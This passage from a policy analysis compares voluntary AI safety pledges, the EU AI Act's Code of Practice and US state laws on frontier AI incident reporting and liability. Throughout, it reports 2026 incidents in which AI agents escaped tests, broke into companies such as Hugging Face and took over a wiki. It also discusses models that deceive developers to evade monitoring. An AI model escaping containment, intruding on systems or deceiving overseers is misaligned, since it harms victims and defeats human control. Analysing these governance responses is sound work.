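OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, according to a Wired report relayed by Duball. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought the suit. They allege that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law and argue that it cannot excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. The summer's disclosures therefore had a legal consequence, even though Hugging Face was conciliatory and OpenAI's own account mentioned no lawsuit. It is unclear how far OpenAI's admissions helped the plaintiffs, because Hugging Face had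 made the break-in public first. But other developers' lawyers can now cite a real case when they advise against disclosure, and nothing in the accord counters that advice.

### The 2023 commitments

The Biden White House tried a similar approach on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. xAI did not take part.

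The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study the risks to society, and build AI that addresses major social problems. Several of these promises committed companies to giving outsiders information or help, whereas the four layers of 2026 concern only how a company controls its own models and has those controls checked. To share information, the companies also agreed to set up or join a forum, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. This is the clearest case of a pledge leading to something concrete, although the founders had surely planned the Forum before they signed.

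In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into specific criteria and gave a company credit for each criterion that its public disclosures showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half.

The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged slightly more than 50%. This is worrying because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

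A large limitation of the scores is that they reflect only what companies make public. A developer that had excellent security but never discussed it would score zero on weights, the same as a developer with no security. Companies have good reason to keep some of the details from attackers, but they could publish an outside assessor's conclusion without the details. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments. The average also includes companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, which were not building the most capable models and to which parts of the pledge hardly applied.

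OpenAI illustrates the limitation, because it had the best score in 2025 and was responsible for the most serious known break-in of 2026. The researchers measured disclosure, and OpenAI does publish a great deal, so the break-in does not mean they scored it wrongly. But the ranking would have misled a customer who used it to judge how well OpenAI could contain its own models.

### The Seoul commitments

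The pledge that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies from several countries signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. The framework had to identify the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

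METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. Most of the leading American developers met the deadline. xAI published only a draft in February, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and finished it in August. Companies that published late or not at all faced no consequences.

Publishing a framework was also the easier half of the promise, because each company writes its own and can revise it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate protections for them. Both companies publicly explained their changes, and a framework that could not be revised would soon be outdated. But a promise to stop at a threshold is worth much less if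 the company can change the threshold as its models get close to it.

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The dispute ended there because no one had the authority to decide who was right.

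In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to publish frameworks. A company that has published one since then may only be obeying the law, so the Seoul record after that date is weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise to outsiders | Publish models' capabilities and limits | Publish a safety framework | Have an external auditor assess the controls |
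| Deadline | None for most promises | February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027, added after signing |
| Duty to report incidents | None | None | None |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | None |
| Legal protection | None | None | None |

### What a signature tells an outsider

Signing a pledge is evidence that a company is careful only if careful companies are more likely to sign than careless ones. Suppose that half of companies are careful and all of them sign, but 90% of the careless ones also sign because doing so has almost no downside. Learning that a company has signed then raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%.

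A published audit would be better evidence. If 90% of careful companies pass it but only 30% of careless ones do, a pass raises the probability that a company is careful from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but the audit would still be better evidence if they were somewhat different, as long as the auditor is willing to fail a client and the public learns the result.

The same arithmetic would make any company that refused to sign look careless, since only careless companies refuse in the example. That would be unfair to Microsoft and Amazon, which may have declined for reasons unrelated to safety or may never have been asked.

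A signature does give outsiders a text to hold the company to. The British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made, and Wang and colleagues needed the 2023 commitments to score companies against. Both had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, and the 2026 accord does not require its signatories to publish an auditor's findings.

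## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one voluntary way to comply with a mandatory law, the AI Act. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) in the EU, wherever the company is based. Unlike SAFE and the White House accord, the Code is backed by a regulator, the European Commission, which receives incident reports from companies and can fine them.

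### How the Code relates to the AI Act

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright help any provider show that it meets Article 53 of the Act. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them, reduce the risks they pose, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

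A signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it does these things. This evidence is weaker than the presumption of compliance that comes with a recognised European standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code also creates no binding duties of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission can fine a signatory that breaks a promise in the Code only if the signatory has also broken the Act.

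A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Code is therefore likely to be the standard even for companies that rejected it.

In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This was a small concession, because the Commission could not fine any provider under these rules before August 2026.

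The guidelines and the Act offer signatories more lasting benefits. The Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce a penalty but does not rule one out.

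### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories and did not explain the difference. Eight are large companies or well-known model developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

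| Company | Code of Practice | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed in full | Not members |
| Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed in full | Members |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Safety and security chapter only | Member, as SpaceXAI |
| Meta | Refused | Not a member |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Leads it |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also said Europe's approach would hold back frontier models and the European businesses that build on them. A Commission spokesman replied that companies that did not sign would have to prove compliance in another way and might face closer scrutiny.

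Kaplan had a point about scope, since the Code is much more detailed than the Act and covers some matters that the Act leaves vague. His complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that rejects the one method the Commission has already approved has to guess whether its own will be good enough. Meta does gain one advantage, which is that it can't be accused of breaking the Code's commitments because it didn't sign.

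xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. The Commission's answer is that xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The Code's separate chapters thus let xAI accept the incident-reporting rules without accepting a copyright policy it opposed. The Open Secure AI Alliance could use the same approach to separate SAFE from its support for open models.

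OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code but stayed out of the alliance. The most likely reason they signed is that the Act would bind them anyway, so signing added little to their obligations and made compliance easier to prove. Signing also gave them a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which discusses how to apply the Code and is chaired by the Commission's AI Office. Adverse selection is a smaller problem here than in a purely voluntary scheme, because a company with something to hide cannot escape the reporting duty by refusing to sign.

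### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its result, which must be one of four harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
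- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list of four harms does not include hacking, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. If an agent breaks into a company and reads some routine internal documents, the event looks reportable under the Code but may involve none of the Act's four harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail in such conflicts, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report.

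OpenAI may have taken a narrow view of this kind. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki. OpenAI also filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers had revealed in September that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted attack. If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident, but the AI Office still learned of the matter from someone other than the company.

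The Code defines near misses in the usual way but does not make companies report them individually. Companies must consider them when they review their safety measures. If a serious incident follows, their report on it must include any patterns that seem connected to it. Under these rules, OpenAI's warnings of May and June might have reached the AI Office only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

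### Deadlines and recipients

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

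The time limit for the first report starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role. It must also describe the company's response and recommend what the authorities should do. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

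Companies send reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The reporting rules do not require them to tell the victim or other developers, whereas SAFE is meant to inform both. If a company's agent broke into an organisation's systems, the company could therefore meet every European deadline without the organisation learning of the break-in, unless another law, such as data protection law, required a warning.

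Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives a general deadline of 15 days, shortened to ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), so it does not help a model developer decide which break-ins are serious enough to report.

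The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply. The proposal left the reporting duty in Article 55 in place, and the Commission's power to enforce it took effect on schedule.

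### What protection a report earns

The AI Office must keep reports confidential under Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other sensitive information. Officials may still open a case, however. Article 78 also binds only the authorities and not the company, so an American plaintiff could still ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over its copy of a report.

In a recital of the Code, an introductory passage that helps readers interpret the rules, the signatories recognise that "the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission ...". The recital does not bind a court or an injured third party. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the statement with European data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

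Even if everyone respected the sentence, it would protect a company only from the claim that reporting was a confession. The facts in the report could still be used against the company. A root-cause analysis has to describe any safeguards that failed, which is much of what a plaintiff needs to prove negligence. Companies that follow the Code must also record relevant information before anything goes wrong and keep their incident records for at least five years, so the Code creates the same kind of evidence as SAFE.

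Neither the Act nor the Code gives a reporting company immunity from fines, legal privilege for the report or protection from lawsuits. European lawmakers had already granted such protections in other areas of law before the AI Act. The first member of a cartel to confess to the Commission can avoid its entire fine, and courts in EU countries cannot order its confession disclosed to people suing for damages. In Germany, authorities can use a company's notice of a data breach against it in criminal or fining proceedings only if the company agrees.

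Article 93 comes closest to a safe harbour. If a company offers to fix a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This resembles the FAA's programme for airlines, where an airline agrees on a fix and receives a letter instead of a fine. But the Commission does not have to accept the offer, and a company can make one whether or not it reported the incident itself.

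Private claims depend mainly on national law. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive compensates individuals rather than businesses, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty AI system but not a company in Hugging Face's position.

The Code gives firmer protection to outsiders. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing private data. A signatory normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. The Code also lists ways to build a healthy attitude to risk, one of which is not punishing employees who take their concerns to the authorities.

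All this makes a hidden incident more likely to emerge, which raises q, the chance of exposure in the inequality used earlier. European law also raises M, the extra cost of concealment, but barely changes D, the cost of disclosure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million for failing to report. But if the chance of exposure is only 5%, that fine adds €30 million to the expected cost of silence. A company that expects disclosure to bring lawsuits costing more than that might still prefer to keep quiet.

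### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulation on how the Commission conducts evaluations and fining proceedings took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

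The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published the list.

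The Commission's public tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for AI providers to get their models under control. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

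Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent requests but did not name the recipients. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of.

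There is no public record of a fine, corrective order or recall by early December, and no evidence that the AI Office has treated signatories more leniently. The two companies that Euronews named had signed the Code in full, while Meta, which had refused and whose model had also broken into a company, was not named. This does not mean that signing counts against a company, since OpenAI's incident was the most serious, Anthropic disclosed several, and Meta may have received similar questions in private. The promised difference in treatment may appear only when the Commission sets its first fine.

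The Office has limited resources. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It also depends on the companies for much of what it knows. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that the Office could compare developers without telling them what to choose. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. On-site inspectors would raise the chance of exposure far more than document requests would, but they would need developers' cooperation or a new law.

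### When a test model escapes before release

Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and it is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Suppose an unreleased agent escapes during a test on 1 March and copies a customer database from a Dutch delivery company. The agent's developer finds the logs on 20 March.

On the narrow reading, the developer has no obligations to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. As Huxiu points out, the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" also depend on a model being made available in Europe. Another article excludes research and testing before release. For this reason, the lawyers Constantin cites in October consider testing outside the Act's scope. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging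 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had noted in August that the rules might not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blamed.

The broad reading starts from the purpose of Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life, so an early version and the finished product count as the same model. A recital to the Act makes an exception for internal use only where the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, which implies that a developer cannot always avoid the rules by keeping a model in-house. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

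If the broad reading is right, the developer must then decide whether the escape was a serious incident. The copied database contains personal details, so the break-in may have violated data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The break-in is probably also a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, so the first report is due by 25 March. If the incident is still unresolved, an update is due by 22 April. If the agent had copied only delivery routes, it would be harder to find one of the Act's four harms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

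| Model that escapes | Narrow reading of the Act | Broad reading of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A released model, tested without its usual safeguards | Covered | Covered |
| An early version of a model released later | Not covered at the time of the escape | Covered from the start of training |
| A research model that the developer never releases | Not covered | Covered if its internal use supports products or affects people's rights |

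The Act's exclusion for research has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet is not such a trial, although a test that deliberately gives a model internet access might be.

Signing matters most if the narrow reading is correct. Signatories have promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which the Code expressly says includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have promised to report an escape that the Act did not cover, while Meta would not. The Commission could not fine a signatory for breaking that promise alone, but it could stop accepting the Code as evidence that the company complies and ask for other proof.

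The broad reading seems stronger for early versions of a product, because under the narrow reading a developer would not have to report an escape that happened a week before launch. The narrow reading is stronger for a pure research model, since a recital cannot override the wording of a definition. The Hugging Face case does not settle the question. OpenAI reported it even though its internal research model had played the largest confirmed part, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the company may have done so only out of caution.

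Only the EU's courts can give a binding answer, and they may not do so until a company challenges a fine. In the meantime, the Commission could state in its guidelines that it expects reports on escapes during testing. Companies could still dispute its view of the law, but they could no longer say they did not know what it expected.

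## State incident-reporting laws and liability-shield bills in the United States

A developer that doesn't join SAFE must still report its most serious incidents to state governments. California's SB 53 has required such reports since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. These laws can keep a report confidential, but they are not known to prevent penalties or lawsuits over the incident it describes. Other bills would limit developers' liability, mostly in return for published documents or an audit rather than for incident reports.

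### Which companies and incidents the laws cover

The three laws share a template that began in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. All frontier developers must report incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a safety framework. Only large frontier developers face a penalty for failing to report incidents.

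Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the four developers missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance, almost certainly meet both tests. Most of the alliance's members do not train models of this size, so the state laws and SAFE cover largely different companies.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authority, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
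- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that this definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

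California's law also leaves out the break-ins of 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the item on deception might have applied. KQED noted that OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to break into another company's servers, so one could argue that the test was not designed to provoke the escape. But the state would also have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just finding a way out, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially risen.

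Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight members of Congress from California had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It might have covered Hugging Face, though lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased.

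### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and the attorney general |
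| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Immunity for the reported event | None | None known | None known |

California and Illinois also require incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to be reported to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasises New York's shorter deadline as one of the state's main departures from California's law. New York's penalties are also higher for repeat violations, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

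When the deadline starts may matter as much as its length. Suppose staff see strong evidence of an incident on 1 March, but their managers don't accept that it was an incident until 20 March. Under the Illinois rule described in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the company would probably have to report by 4 March. In California, it could say that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April to report it. The Illinois wording gives a company less reason to delay concluding that an incident occurred.

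The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, whereas the EU's maximum fine for the same company is at least €15 million. If a hidden incident has a 5% chance of being discovered, California's fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would cost far more, so the fine matters mainly as a sign that the company broke the law.

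### How voluntary standards become enforceable

SB 53 gives voluntary standards some legal force. A large developer's framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The company must follow that framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. For example, if OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would report near misses to SAFE, California could fine it for failing to do so, even though SAFE cannot fine anyone.

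This also gives companies a reason to promise less. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. The law requires each framework to cover ten topics but leaves most of the detail to the company.

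The Illinois audits have a similar weakness, since an auditor could give a company a clean report for faithfully carrying out a weak framework. According to a summary of SB 315 by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own framework and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The audit would still show whether staff record incidents and pass them on, which outsiders can't check in California.

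A developer could also satisfy the state laws by following federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that chooses to follow it complies with SB 53 if it meets those requirements and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. In Illinois, the emergency agency must designate equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither state can designate SAFE, because it is a private scheme, but a federal agency could adopt SAFE's definitions in guidance that the states might accept.

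### Confidential reports that a court can still use

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. Illinois also exempts certain incident reports, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). New York agencies can already withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger computer security, which would protect parts of many reports.

None of this gives companies immunity. SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law" and does not bar the use of a report as evidence, so a victim could obtain the developer's copy through discovery. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to withhold documents because they are incriminating.

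Regulators can get the report even more easily. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general. The final version sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not sue companies but may pass a report to other state agencies, the legislature or the federal government. Its role therefore only superficially resembles NASA's in aviation. Before sharing a report, the office must consider risks to trade secrets and security, but it need not consider whether the report would help a prosecutor. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the report directly and is the only official who can seek penalties under the law.

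Carahsoft notes that SB 315 creates no private right of action. A hospital therefore could not sue a developer just for failing to file a report in Illinois. It could still sue for negligence over the break-in itself, because failing to create a new right to sue does not remove existing ones.

SB 53 protects companies against some honest mistakes. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, and the ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic, which played down its break-ins in July and withdrew part of the explanation in September, could have relied on a rule like this if the incidents had been reportable. But the rule protects only against the state's penalty for a false statement, not against private lawsuits.

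Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that companies in New York can qualify their liability by explaining in a report what they and third parties each controlled. A developer in Anthropic's position could describe its contractor's part in leaving an internet connection open. A court might find this explanation persuasive, but would not have to accept it.

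### The first year of SB 53

There is no public count of the incident reports that companies have filed under SB 53. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the state's confidential portal for incident reports and for companies' regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the governor and the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. Because there are few frontier developers and the reporting threshold is high, the first summary could be almost empty, and readers would not know whether companies had few incidents or did not report them.

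California's attorney general has pursued OpenAI under older laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported the subpoena in September, and the state sued in mid-November. The state alleges in the attorney general's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

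The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's power to stop a public nuisance and on its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days and calls it "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

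That allegation closely matches the warnings OpenAI listed in its own technical report, though the state also had subpoena power and might have obtained the same facts anyway. Like the private class action, the suit gives developers' lawyers a reason to advise against candour. But it also shows the risk of seeming uncooperative, because the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

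Under the state's reading of SB 53, the attack was not reportable, so OpenAI had complied with the law's incident rules. It was sued anyway. The reporting law does not provide a safe harbour, and might do so only if the legislature added one.

### Proposals to widen reporting

In August, before the state sued, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face incident. The reversal makes commercial sense because a company that discloses alone looks worse than competitors that keep quiet, and a broader duty would make them disclose too. Most of the matter was also public by then, so OpenAI had less to fear from a wider definition.

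On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on AI auditing and propose further rules. The proposals appeared two months later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include more incident reporting, state-written safety standards, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will make most of the decisions.

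The approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and governments check their claims, comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports this approach but adds that the state needs enough information about serious incidents. The present definition fails on this point, because the state learned about the most important AI incident of 2026 the same way everyone else did.

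### California's SB 813

SB 813 was the first bill to include a liability shield. Early drafts in 2025 would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage if an approved private body had certified their models. The version that Newsom signed in 2026 gives developers much less protection.

Under the new law, the state will approve "independent verification organisations", which a California Assembly analysis calls "effectively super-auditors". They can assess whether an AI system goes beyond the legal minimum, but companies don't have to use them. If a company is audited and later sued over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Criteria for approving the auditors are due by 1 May 2027.

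The benefit is modest because courts often already let a defendant show that it followed recognised safety practices. An audit could also hurt the company if it found a problem that nobody fixed. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill, several AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. That line-up makes more sense for a law that mainly builds a market for auditors than for a generous liability shield. A related law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029.

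### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. The RISE Act would protect AI developers when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals make errors while using AI to serve a client.

A developer would have to publish the specification that governs its model's behaviour and a model card that describes how the model was trained and tested. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known limits and ways of failing, and update these documents within 30 days of discovering an important new failure. If it did not, and the omission caused harm, it would lose its immunity. The shield would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

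Suppose a doctor asks a model to check a prescription and it misses a dangerous drug interaction. Under the bill, if the developer had disclosed that the model was unreliable on interactions, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. This makes sense if the doctor could have checked the answer, but much less sense if the warning was on page 80 of a technical document. The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because no professional was using OpenAI's agents to serve a client.

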